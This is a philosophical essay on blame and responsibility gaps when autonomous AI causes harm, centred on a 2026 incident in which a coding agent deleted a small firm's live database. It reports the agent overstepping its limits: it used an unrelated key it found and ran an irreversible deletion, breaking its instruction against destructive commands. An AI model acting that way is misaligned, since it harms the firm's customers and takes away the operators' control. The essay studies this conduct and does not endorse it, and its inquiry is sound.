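# Whether anyone can be fittingly blamed when autonomous AI causes harm

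## What blame is and when it fits

Blame is a response to someone who seems to have done wrong. People can express it through a reproach, a demand for an apology or a call for punishment, or they can privately feel resentment. Someone who deserves this response is blameworthy. It is usually easy to identify a blameworthy person, because some human being did the harm. It is harder when the harm comes from an AI agent, a system that pursues a task through many steps without anyone approving each one, because the agent can do damage that no human being chose or foresaw. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame for such damage and, if someone does, whether it is the people who built the system, the company that sold it, the person who used it or the system itself.

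### The PocketOS deletion

A fairly ordinary case from 2026 has most of the features that matter. PocketOS is a small firm whose software car rental businesses use to run reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, an AI coding agent deleted the firm's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider.

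It needed a digital key for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that nobody at the firm knew the key could also delete data. A single command deleted the volume in nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live customer data and the backups.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, while PocketOS ran on a three-month-old backup. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway then recovered the data, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported on the company's blog in *Your AI wants to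 nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, so the lasting damage was much smaller than Crane first feared.

Several parties contributed to the harm. PocketOS set the agent to work and left the key where the agent could find it. The company behind Cursor built the tool and, by Crane's account, advertised guardrails against this kind of command. Anthropic developed the model. Railway ran a system in which a single request could permanently erase a volume. The rental businesses and the people at their counters were harmed but had no part in causing it.

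Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of Anthropic's share. Much of the internet blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026). In Railway's post, Abdelwahab conceded that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from the dashboard, while the same deletion by direct command took effect at once (Railway has since added the delay there too). The post also maintains that Railway offered keys with narrower powers, though the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious, whereas Crane says every Railway key was in effect all-powerful. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), interpreted Railway's post as an apparent admission of some culpability.

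### Causing, deserving blame and having to pay

People in such a quarrel often confuse three things, one of which is causal responsibility. The agent's command, the stray key and the missing confirmation step all caused the loss, because the data would have survived if any one of them had been different. But something can cause harm without being blameworthy, as a storm or a toddler can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person may well be blameless.

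Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise answer for it, and it can exist without blameworthiness. An employer may have to pay for damage a careless delivery driver caused, even if the employer hired and trained the driver well. The kind of liability matters here. Compensation makes up for a loss, so the amount depends on the size of the loss, and it hardly matters to the victim who pays. An insurer can therefore pay a driver's damages. Punishment condemns a wrong, so it matters a great deal who receives it, and an insurer could not serve a prison sentence in the driver's place.

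So if a court ordered Railway to refund every rental business, that would not show that anyone at Railway deserved blame. Courts have yet to work out even the payments. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

### Control and knowledge

On most accounts, a person is blameworthy only if they had control over what happened and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing.

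Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a person can control an act without having been able to do otherwise, contrary to the natural reading of "control". Jones is considering some act. Black wants him to do it and will interfere with his thinking at the first sign of doubt. Jones never doubts, so Black does nothing and Jones acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. Critics question whether the example closes off every alternative, but it has persuaded many philosophers to explain control in some other way. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain it as guidance, which means that the act comes from a process of thought that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. A hypnotised person lacks this kind of control because no reason would have changed what they did.

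Nobody at PocketOS or Railway guided the deletion in this sense. They guided earlier actions, storing a key and designing a command, and any responsibility they have for the lost data has to derive from those. As Carolina Sartorio states the principle for such cases, someone who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, if they met the knowledge condition.

Blame therefore depends heavily on knowledge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* treats as a requirement on the person's cognitive state. Lawyers and philosophers grade fault partly by that state. Suppose a human contractor had deleted the volume. If they wanted to ruin PocketOS, they acted with intent. If they suspected that the volume might hold live data and deleted it anyway to save an hour, they were reckless, because they consciously took a serious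 risk without good reason. If the possibility never occurred to them, though a careful contractor would have checked, they were negligent.

Negligence is the most likely charge against the humans in this case, but it is hard to explain why people deserve blame for something that never crossed their minds. One common answer is that the fault lies in an earlier choice. A drunk driver may lack control and awareness at the moment of the crash, but chose to drink. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman go further, arguing that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from some act that the person knew to be wrong at the time. By that standard, Crane is blameless unless Crane at some point skipped a precaution while knowing it was wrong to do so. The same goes for whoever designed Railway's deletion command.

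Other philosophers, called attributionists, reject this strict test. They hold that people can be to blame for whatever reflects their own judgments about what matters, and that failing to notice a danger to others can show how little weight someone gives to their interests. The strict test would excuse many ordinary wrongdoers, including slaveowners who sincerely thought slavery permissible and never knowingly ignored evidence to the contrary. So even if the test is correct, it gives no special reason to think that people are blameless when AI causes harm, and an argument for that conclusion needs a narrower premise.

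### Resentment and the objective stance

The conditions of control and knowledge specify when blame is in order, but not what blame responds to. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave the most influential account of that response in *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). He asked whether people could still hold one another responsible if determinism were true, that is, if earlier events and the laws of nature fixed everything people do. He approached the question through ordinary feelings. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, Strawson observes, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I won't resent the accident.

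The difference lies in what later writers call quality of will, the regard or disregard for others that an act expresses. Resentment does not require malice. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe an intermediate case in which someone knocks you over in a reckless rush to reach somebody else. You will probably resent this less than a deliberate shove, but you will still resent it. Such cases matter for AI because hardly anyone involved wishes the victims ill, and the complaint is usually that someone did not care enough.

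Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses "reactive attitudes". A person's relation to a harm affects which one they feel. The rental clerk with a queue of angry customers may feel resentment, a stranger who reads about it may feel indignation on the clerk's behalf, and an engineer who approved the deletion command may feel guilt. All three rest on the demand that people show one another reasonable regard.

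Excuses and exemptions can both remove resentment. An excuse shows that the injury did not express the disregard it seemed to. If a client gives a contractor the wrong volume number and the contractor deletes that volume in good faith, the contractor can say "I didn't know". The client could still resent the contractor for something else. An exemption concerns the agent as a whole. If a three-year-old hits the keys that confirm a deletion, it would be odd to look for the child's excuse, because people cannot yet demand regard for others from a child that young.

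People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward those they exempt from blame. A nurse hit by a delirious patient, for example, sees the patient as someone to manage and treat. The nurse moves the tray out of reach, asks a doctor about the medication and warns the next shift. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson remarked that you can fight someone you see this way, but you cannot quarrel with them. People can also take this attitude toward ordinary adults, out of curiosity or to get relief from a difficult relationship, but Strawson doubted that anyone could keep it up for long.

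Both stances appear in the PocketOS affair. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the reply as a confession "on the record, in writing". The reply lists the rules the agent had broken, including an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Abdelwahab instead wrote that a next-word predictor will do what next-word predictors do, then discussed narrower keys and undo windows. Live Science cautioned that AI systems generate such apologies from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding what they have done. Even Crane ended up angry at the companies rather than the agent.

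A well-known worry about Strawson's picture is that it can seem to imply that people are responsible because others hold them responsible, whereas common sense says we hold people responsible because they are. If so, a community that resented its delirious patients could not be making a mistake. R. Jay Wallace, whose reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, grants that facts about responsibility depend on human practices but argues that those practices include a commitment to fairness, which critics can appeal to. Some such standard is needed, because otherwise we could settle every question about blame by surveying whom people resent.

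### Three kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" has several moral senses, and an agent may be responsible in one but not another. Gary Watson distinguished two of these senses in the 1990s, and David Shoemaker later added a third.

An act is *attributable* to someone when it shows what that person is like or values. A person is *answerable* for an act when others can ask for the reasons behind it and expect a real reply. A person is *accountable* when others may demand better conduct and respond with anger or sanctions if they don't get it. As Levy puts Watson's idea in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, a person is accountable for an act if it is fair to apply sanctions for it. For Shoemaker, attributability concerns character, answerability concerns judgment about what is worth doing, and accountability concerns regard for other people.

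Susan Wolf's story of JoJo shows how an act might be attributable to someone who isn't accountable for it. JoJo is the son of a sadistic dictator, who raises him to be like himself. JoJo tortures his subjects and is glad to be the sort of man who does. His cruelty is attributable to him, since it expresses everything he values. But Wolf argues that his upbringing left him unable to see that it is wrong, and that it may therefore be unfair to hold him responsible. Watson can accept both that the cruelty is JoJo's own and that the sanctions may be unfair. Attributionists hold instead that people are accountable for any act that reflects their judgments, however they came to have those judgments. The same dispute would arise over any agent whose values other people had instilled.

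*Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that builds on Watson's work, argues that answerability depends on a person's capacities at the time of questioning as well as at the time of the act, and that whoever asks must be ready to listen. Producing an explanation on request may therefore not be enough for answerability. Da Silva (2024) points out in *Responsibility Gaps* that even an account of how a harm came about may leave culpability unresolved. Cursor's makers could explain every step of the deletion, and the rental businesses could still not know whom to resent. Most of the debate about AI concerns blame in the accountability sense.

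### When blame fits

To fear something is to see it as dangerous, so fear of a harmless house spider is mistaken, even if it is understandable. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly. On Rosen's account of blame, which applies this idea, to be blameworthy for an act is to be an appropriate target of resentment for it, which means that the thoughts contained in the resentment are true.

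Which thoughts are those? The answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy differ in ways that matter. Peter Graham's is the leanest: the person violated a moral requirement of respect. Jada Strabbing's version is that the person showed too little good will and could have shown more. Rosen thinks that resentment includes the thought that the person showed an objectionable pattern of concern, and also that the person deserves to suffer for it. The more resentment contains, the harder it is for anything to be a fitting target. A company might well violate a requirement of respect, but it is much less clear that a company can suffer. (Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson doubt that fit is a matter of true thoughts at all and speak of correct appraisal, but they too tie it to getting the object right.)

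Whether an emotion is fitting does not depend on whether it does any good. If someone offers you a thousand dollars to be afraid of the spider, you have an excellent reason to try to fear it, but the spider is still harmless, so the fear still doesn't fit. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. Similarly, if widespread public blame of one Railway engineer would push every cloud provider to add a confirmation step, that might be a reason to start it. But this benefit cannot make the engineer blameworthy, because it would be the same even if the engineer had argued for a confirmation step and been overruled.

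Not everyone has accepted this. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking where punishment or reward will work. J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961, and critics object that it could sometimes recommend treating people as blameworthy even when everyone knows they are innocent. In Strawson's essay, an imagined critic complains that the usefulness of blame is "not even the right sort of basis" for it, and many readers take Strawson to agree. McGeer (2014), however, reads Strawson as a consequentialist, someone who justifies practices by their results.

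Manuel Vargas defends the practice of blame as a whole by arguing that it helps people become better moral agents. We can accept that defense and still judge each case by what the person did, just as we can value courts for their benefits without treating those benefits as evidence that a particular defendant is guilty. Something like this middle position seems right.

Even when blame is fitting, it can be cruel or pointless, so fit doesn't settle whether to blame. Many philosophers also think that a hypocrite lacks the standing to express blame. A software founder who also leaves keys with unrestricted access in old files is in a poor position to criticize Crane, even if the criticism is accurate.

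To blame someone fittingly when an AI agent does harm, as in the PocketOS case, we have to pick out a party (Crane, an engineer, one of the companies, or the agent) and show that resentment of that party would be accurate. The usual conditions are that the party controlled something that led to the deletion, knew or should have known where it might lead, and showed too little regard for the people it would harm. It is not enough that the party was one of the causes, could afford to pay, or would be more careful after a public scolding. If no party meets the conditions but it still seems that someone should be to blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. If people still want someone punished, there is also what John Danaher calls a retribution gap.

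## The argument that no one can be fittingly blamed

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argues that no one can justly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Later writers on blame and AI usually start from these two articles.

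### How makers lose control

Matthias begins with the usual rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The rule bases responsibility on control, because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do and so decide what happens. It applies even to a candle, which people know how to use without a written manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

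Sometimes neither party has control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance. So he accepts that some losses have no culprit. But he worries that learning machines will cause more and more harms that nobody controlled, in situations where we think justice requires someone to answer for them.

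Suppose the vehicle steers itself and records which kinds of terrain were hard to cross. If it falls into a hole now, the operator did not give the command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the software was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had recorded on Mars. Matthias gives similar examples of a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a robot pet that learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child.

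His medical example is different. A system that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist almost never misses a cancer, but it gives more false alarms. The programmers knew that some healthy patients would get a frightening diagnosis. They seem blameless mainly because the trade-off was reasonable, rather than because they lost control of the system.

Matthias describes the loss of control as a series of steps. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program, explain it and fix it, so every error is the programmer's own. In an expert system, the programmer supplies facts and rules, and the software searches for conclusions in an order that the programmer may not know. But people can still read the rules and correct a bad one. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights instead of readable rules, and its makers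 can find out what it will do only by testing it.

Even tests become less useful if the system keeps learning by trial and error while in use, because its behavior keeps changing. Such a system learns partly by making mistakes, so its maker has to permit them. In genetic programming, a simulated process of variation and selection writes the program. An autonomous agent operates out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear about a fault too late to step in. By this stage the programmer has gone from writing code to creating "software organisms", and much of the control the maker has lost has passed to the machine's surroundings.

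Putting a person in charge of every decision wouldn't help much. The cancer system is meant for places with no expert to check it, and nobody could direct 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower in real time.

According to Matthias, society therefore has to choose between giving up these machines and accepting some harms for which no one is responsible. He thinks people won't give them up, because simpler machines can't explore planets, control traffic or diagnose disease. But he also thinks it unjust to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control, so he concludes that moral practice and the law must find a way to address the gap. He didn't say how in 2004, but in *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility that might apply to machines. He later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means taking on large companies such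 as Google and Apple.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion look broader than it is. If his argument works, there may be nobody to blame, but someone may still have to compensate the victims.

A more serious difficulty is that the manufacturer may know very well that some lifts will strand some people, even though it can't know that a particular lift will strand a particular executive. Matthias replies in a footnote that even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to settle who is responsible. This reply seems too quick, because people often deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, as drunk drivers do. Matthias does allow that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he calls that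 a different point, while many of his critics consider it the main one.

### The aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines a military aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. He rules out any malfunction or confusion about the target. The aircraft acts knowingly and for reasons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or because it wanted revenge for robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

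The programmers would be to blame if they had been careless. But if they warned the military that the system might attack the wrong targets, Sparrow argues, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

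That seems to leave the commanding officer. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, because an officer who orders fire accepts that risk. Sparrow grants that this may be fair when a weapon is merely unpredictable. He thinks it becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, since the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. He also finds the artillery comparison odd because it implies that more autonomous weapons are less reliable, whereas people expect "smart" weapons to be more accurate than ordinary ones.

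As for the machine, Sparrow holds that nothing can be morally responsible unless we can at least imagine punishing it. He argues that docking a machine's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that could move us. We would have to be able to feel sympathy for it, and to feel that we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and we would have to care about its death in battle as we do about a human soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of building it. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard.

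The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. But the objection is about punishment, and blame may require less. On Rosen's account of resentment, a machine that can't suffer is never a fitting target, but on Graham's less demanding account it still might be.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers suggests a better reason to think that the machine isn't to blame. Children can suffer, but they aren't fitting targets of punishment because they don't fully understand the moral side of what they do, and so can't connect the punishment with the crime. Yet they make real choices, and Sparrow argues that the adults who send them into battle don't control those choices. A child assassin may be more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height, but might still kill the wrong person. He thinks some agents, in a range with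 blurry edges, are too autonomous for others to be responsible for what they do but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. He expects robot weapons to enter that range and stay there for the foreseeable future.

The comparison also creates a problem for Sparrow. Most of us would blame an adult who sends a child to kill, and probably more harshly than one who sends a trained soldier. Sparrow could reply that we blame the adult for using the child rather than for each death. But if the adult used the child in order to cause deaths, or knew that deaths were likely, these two kinds of blame are hard to separate.

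Sparrow concludes that using such weapons in war would be unethical. He accepts that having a person approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of air combat and the weakness of radio links to lead armies to drop the requirement. Even a person who makes the final decision may depend on a machine's judgment. For example, a fighter pilot might fire at an icon on a screen because an AI system has marked it as an enemy.

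### The shared argument

The case for a gap often proceeds by elimination, as Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, points out. Its defenders rule out one candidate after another until nobody is left. We can state the argument in general terms:

1. An AI agent does something harmful, and a human being who did the same thing would deserve blame.
2. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
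3. No one who built, sold or used the agent meets those conditions.
4. The agent itself can't deserve blame.
5. There is no other candidate, such as a company considered separately from the people in it.
6. So no one deserves blame for the harm.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further by offering a proof that, under certain formal conditions, accountability is impossible in groups of humans and AI agents. The dispute is then about whether those conditions hold in real cases.

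Most critics reject premise 3 and say that some human does meet the conditions. Himmelreich argues that a commander who can't control whether a drone bombs a particular group still controls the risk of such a bombing. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that self-driving cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated forms of agency, but denies that they act on their own. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that people can deserve blame indirectly, for failing to prevent a harm earlier, when they could have.

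Philosophers who think companies can deserve blame in their own right, such as Philip Pettit, reject premise 5. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that AI adds no new problem here, because either many people each contributed to the harm or a collective is responsible for it. A few philosophers reject premise 4 and hold that a machine could be responsible.

One could also revise premise 2. Da Silva describes Maximilian Kiener's proposal that someone could take responsibility for a harm after the fact. More generally, Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, sort writers on gaps by whether they think being responsible or the practice of holding people responsible comes first, which is the question Strawson's picture raised. They found no author who believed in gaps and thought the practice comes first. That isn't surprising, since if the practice comes first, a settled practice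 of blaming commanders might be enough to close the gap.

Others accept the conclusion but don't think it matters much. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci 2021) discusses the view of Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. People find this acceptable if everyone took reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller think the same standard should apply to AI. John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are even desirable.

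Premise 1 distinguishes a responsibility gap from bad luck, since nobody thinks a landslide leaves such a gap. But Himmelreich, who includes the comparison with a human in his definition of a gap, notes that it also applies to animals. If a bear mauls a hiker, the bear isn't to blame and perhaps nobody else is either, though a human who did the same would be. Few people would call this a responsibility gap.

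One could add that blame is fitting when an AI agent does harm, even though no human deserves it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a gap this way, and then argue that the idea is incoherent. I think they are right, at least about machines that can't deserve blame. Resentment is fitting only if it has a fitting target, though people can feel it without one. Comparing the machine with a human explains why people feel that someone must be to blame, but it can't show that they are right.

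### Total gaps and shortfalls

In the PocketOS case, premise 3 looks too strong. Somebody left a powerful key where the agent could find it, somebody designed a delete command with no confirmation step, and perhaps both were a little careless. But a human contractor who used that key to delete the data, knowing that the instructions forbade it, would deserve much more blame than either of them. The case would therefore be a shortfall, in which some people deserve some blame but less than the harm seems to warrant, rather than a total gap, in which nobody deserves any.

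Da Silva counts both as responsibility gaps, following a definition by Sebastian Köhler and colleagues. One of his examples, taken from Pettit, is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts couldn't identify any individual whose fault seemed serious enough to match the disaster.

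A shortfall in blame is easier to establish than a total gap, but it is also less puzzling. The claim that there is a shortfall assumes that the size of the harm determines how much blame there should be, which is doubtful if blame responds to quality of will. Someone who leaves a key in the wrong file is just as careless if no AI agent ever finds it. Several small lapses can together cause a terrible harm, and the people involved may still deserve only the blame that small lapses deserve.

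Total gaps are harder to find. The best candidates may be agents without an identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep running after their owners die, and agents whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies. Even these may not be total gaps. The person behind a shell company may be fully blameworthy but hard to find. A dead owner can't be punished, but may have deserved blame for leaving the agent running with nobody in charge.

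In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the current concept of a responsibility gap defective. They propose dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps", where it is difficult to find out whom to blame, and "control misalignments", the deeper problem that the term was meant to capture.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They call the problem that concerned Matthias and Sparrow the *culpability gap*, and illustrate it with a crash involving an automated car. The driver, the carmaker, the software suppliers, the regulators and the other drivers whose data trained the system all had some influence on how the car behaved. Each may have a legitimate excuse, because none could reasonably have predicted or prevented the crash.

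The *moral accountability gap* arises when people lose the ability to explain their actions to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient the reasons for it. Despite the gap's name, this ability is closer to what Shoemaker calls answerability than to what he calls accountability. The *public accountability gap* arises when officials can't explain their decisions to citizens. Virginia Eubanks has described private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

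The *active responsibility gap* concerns duties to prevent harm. People who design or use AI may not recognise these duties, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager who believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting people's privacy isn't her job. They also imagine soldiers who know the laws of war but haven't had enough training to resist pressure to misuse a new weapon.

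These problems can occur together, but Da Silva objects to grouping them because solving one may leave the others unsolved. An active responsibility gap can even be a reason to doubt that there is a culpability gap. If the manager gives no thought to her customers' privacy, her indifference may be what makes her blameworthy when the product harms them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Large bureaucracies and companies already spread decisions over so many people that it can be hard to blame any of them. They think AI adds to this problem by making the results harder to predict and explain.

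### Autonomous or only unpredictable

Matthias's argument requires only a machine that its makers and operators can't adequately predict or control. He sets aside whether machines are intelligent, because the responsibility gap he describes concerns the people around them. But Sparrow's artillery example shows why unpredictability may not be enough to rule out blame. An officer can be responsible for ordering a barrage without knowing where every shell will land. Likewise, someone who deploys an unpredictable machine may know they are taking a risk, and may deserve blame for taking it.

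Sparrow needs a more demanding kind of autonomy, in which an agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends. He says that nobody else can be responsible for what such an agent does, but admits in a note that this is oversimplified, since others may have helped the agent or created the circumstances in which it acted. For example, someone who hires a killer shares responsibility for the murder even though the killer freely chose to commit it. Also, the more a machine resembles a human agent, the harder it is to defend premise 4, that the machine can't deserve blame.

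The AI agents of 2026 fit Matthias's description fairly well. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists influences on their behavior, including the developer's and user's instructions, the text the model generates, the tools it uses and the other agents it interacts with. Nobody at PocketOS expected its agent to delete the live data. But nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent had changed through learning on the job, a feature Matthias stresses.

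*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that it is hard to blame any one person for what an agent does because nobody has complete control over it. But blame doesn't require complete control. Nobody has complete control over a car or an employee either, and several people can deserve blame for the same harm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that responsibility for what agents do is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs. It leaves open who should be responsible: the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent. This uncertainty is a problem for victims, but it doesn't show that none of the three deserves blame.

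Sparrow's description fits these agents less well. The PocketOS agent chose a method nobody had approved, but it was working on a task someone had given it, and there is little sign that it had goals of its own. An agent can work independently for a long time without being autonomous in Sparrow's sense. AIhub published a warning in 2026 that treating this kind of independence as moral agency lets people deflect responsibility.

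For now, the case for a gap depends mostly on how unpredictable agents are, and that can change as people learn from accidents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that legal responsibility for the actions of agents and the failure of machines depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took against them. Foreseeability also matters to blame. The first founder to lose a company's data because an agent found a stray key might honestly say that they had never considered the possibility, but that excuse will be less convincing from the next founder after the publicity about PocketOS.

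## The reply that some person is blameworthy after all

Most critics of the responsibility gap agree with Matthias and Sparrow that nobody chose or predicted the harmful act itself. But somebody decided earlier to set the machine to work, and the critics argue that this person can deserve blame for that decision even if nobody could have foreseen exactly what would follow.

### The decision to take the risk

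*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, makes the argument with the example of a driver who has epilepsy. The driver has a seizure at the wheel, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. They could do nothing once the seizure began, but they knew about their condition, knew that a seizure while driving could hurt someone, and chose to drive anyway. The chapter holds them responsible for the injury, though it leaves open whether they should go to prison.

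Applied to an AI agent, the reasoning goes like this:

1. When the harm happened, nobody controlled what the agent did, and nobody could have predicted that particular act.
2. Earlier, someone decided to build, sell or use the agent, and they did control that decision.
3. That person knew, or should have known, that agents of this kind sometimes cause harm of this kind.
4. They had no good enough reason to expose other people to the risk.
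5. So they deserve blame for taking the risk, and perhaps for the harm as well.

A commander knows that autonomous weapons can kill civilians, but can't know which civilian one will kill. The owner of a self-driving car knows that it might hit a cyclist. The chapter says that users who never thought about these dangers are also blameworthy, because they have a duty to think about them. It compares them to a driver who runs a red light and says they didn't know the rule.

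Himmelreich argues similarly, in answer to Sparrow, that a commander controls the risk of a wrongful bombing even without controlling the bombing. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, adds that armies already divide such decisions among many ranks. On this view, the weapon's creators and the civilian and military leaders above it can all be responsible for what it does.

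Whether someone is blameworthy depends largely on how broadly we describe the harm they should have foreseen. Anyone can foresee that a tool might do some damage, so if that were enough, we could blame someone for almost any harm a tool causes. But requiring people to foresee the exact events is too strict, because nobody could have foreseen that an agent would find PocketOS's domain key in an unrelated file and use it to delete a volume at Railway. A sensible test is whether the description would have given a careful person a reason to act differently. "The agent may use any key it can reach" passes because it is a reason to keep powerful keys out of reach, and "The agent may run a destructive command by mistake" passes because it is a reason to require confirmation.

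The handbook chapter's own argument doesn't use step 4. Its premise is that people who take a risk accept responsibility for the result. That can't be right if responsibility means blameworthiness, because every driver knowingly takes the risk of killing someone. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a sober, careful driver who has an accident, perhaps because the sun was in her eyes. She isn't to blame, however terrible the outcome. The driver with epilepsy is different because the risk was higher than anyone may impose on other road users. If medication had prevented seizures for ten years and a doctor had approved the driving, most of us would probably excuse that driver too.

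The chapter concedes that a gap may remain when the consequences really were unforeseeable. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer in 2017, and Daniel Tigard in 2021, doubted that even these cases are gaps. Löhr reports in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that they worry such cases may simply be accidents. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks agree, and point out that people tend to move too quickly from "something bad happened" to "someone is to blame".

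Together, these replies imply that either someone took an unjustified risk and deserves blame, or nobody did and the harm was an accident. That seems correct, but it doesn't fully answer Matthias, who worried that harms with no culprit would become more common. Suppose careless human drivers cause most crashes today and well-made machines replace them. There may be far fewer crashes, but a larger share will be nobody's fault. The victims of these crashes will have nobody to resent, even if the critics can call the crashes accidents.

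### One failure in 100,000 runs

Suppose an AI agent does something destructive, such as deleting live data, once in every 100,000 runs on average, and a firm runs it a million times a year for its customers. The expected number of incidents is ten a year. If the runs are independent, the chance of a year without an incident is about 1 in 22,000.

The firm can estimate how many customers will lose their data, even though it can't tell which ones. That estimate is enough to decide whether to add a confirmation step, keep better backups or hold back the product.

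The firm is reckless if it knows the failure rate from its own logs and knows that a confirmation step would prevent nine incidents out of ten, but leaves the step out because customers find it annoying. It has then consciously accepted nine avoidable losses a year for a small gain in convenience.

The firm is negligent if it never found out the failure rate but should have. Perhaps it tested the agent 10,000 times, saw no deletions and concluded that the agent was safe. A test of that size has about a 90 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than that, the firm would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. Seeing no deletions in 10,000 tests is therefore a weak excuse for a firm that plans a million runs.

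Running the agent may also be justified. The firm might know the rate, add the confirmation step, keep backups that make most losses recoverable, and warn its customers. If the work is useful enough and the firm has taken every reasonable precaution, it can expect about one incident a year and still not deserve blame when one happens. A railway with enough passengers can expect some to fall on the station stairs, but this doesn't mean it wrongs them by running trains.

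A firm that was negligent before the first incident is reckless by the third if it investigates the first and changes nothing. A customer who runs the agent 100 times, by contrast, has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident and usually has no way to learn the rate. So the argument from foreseeable risk tends to support blaming whoever sees the most runs and can change the product, rather than the customer who was using it.

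In practice, failures may share a cause, such as a software update that makes many agents misread the same instruction. The firm might see no incidents for two years and then twenty in one afternoon. The long-run average would be the same, but a record without incidents would be even weaker evidence of safety.

### Control gaps

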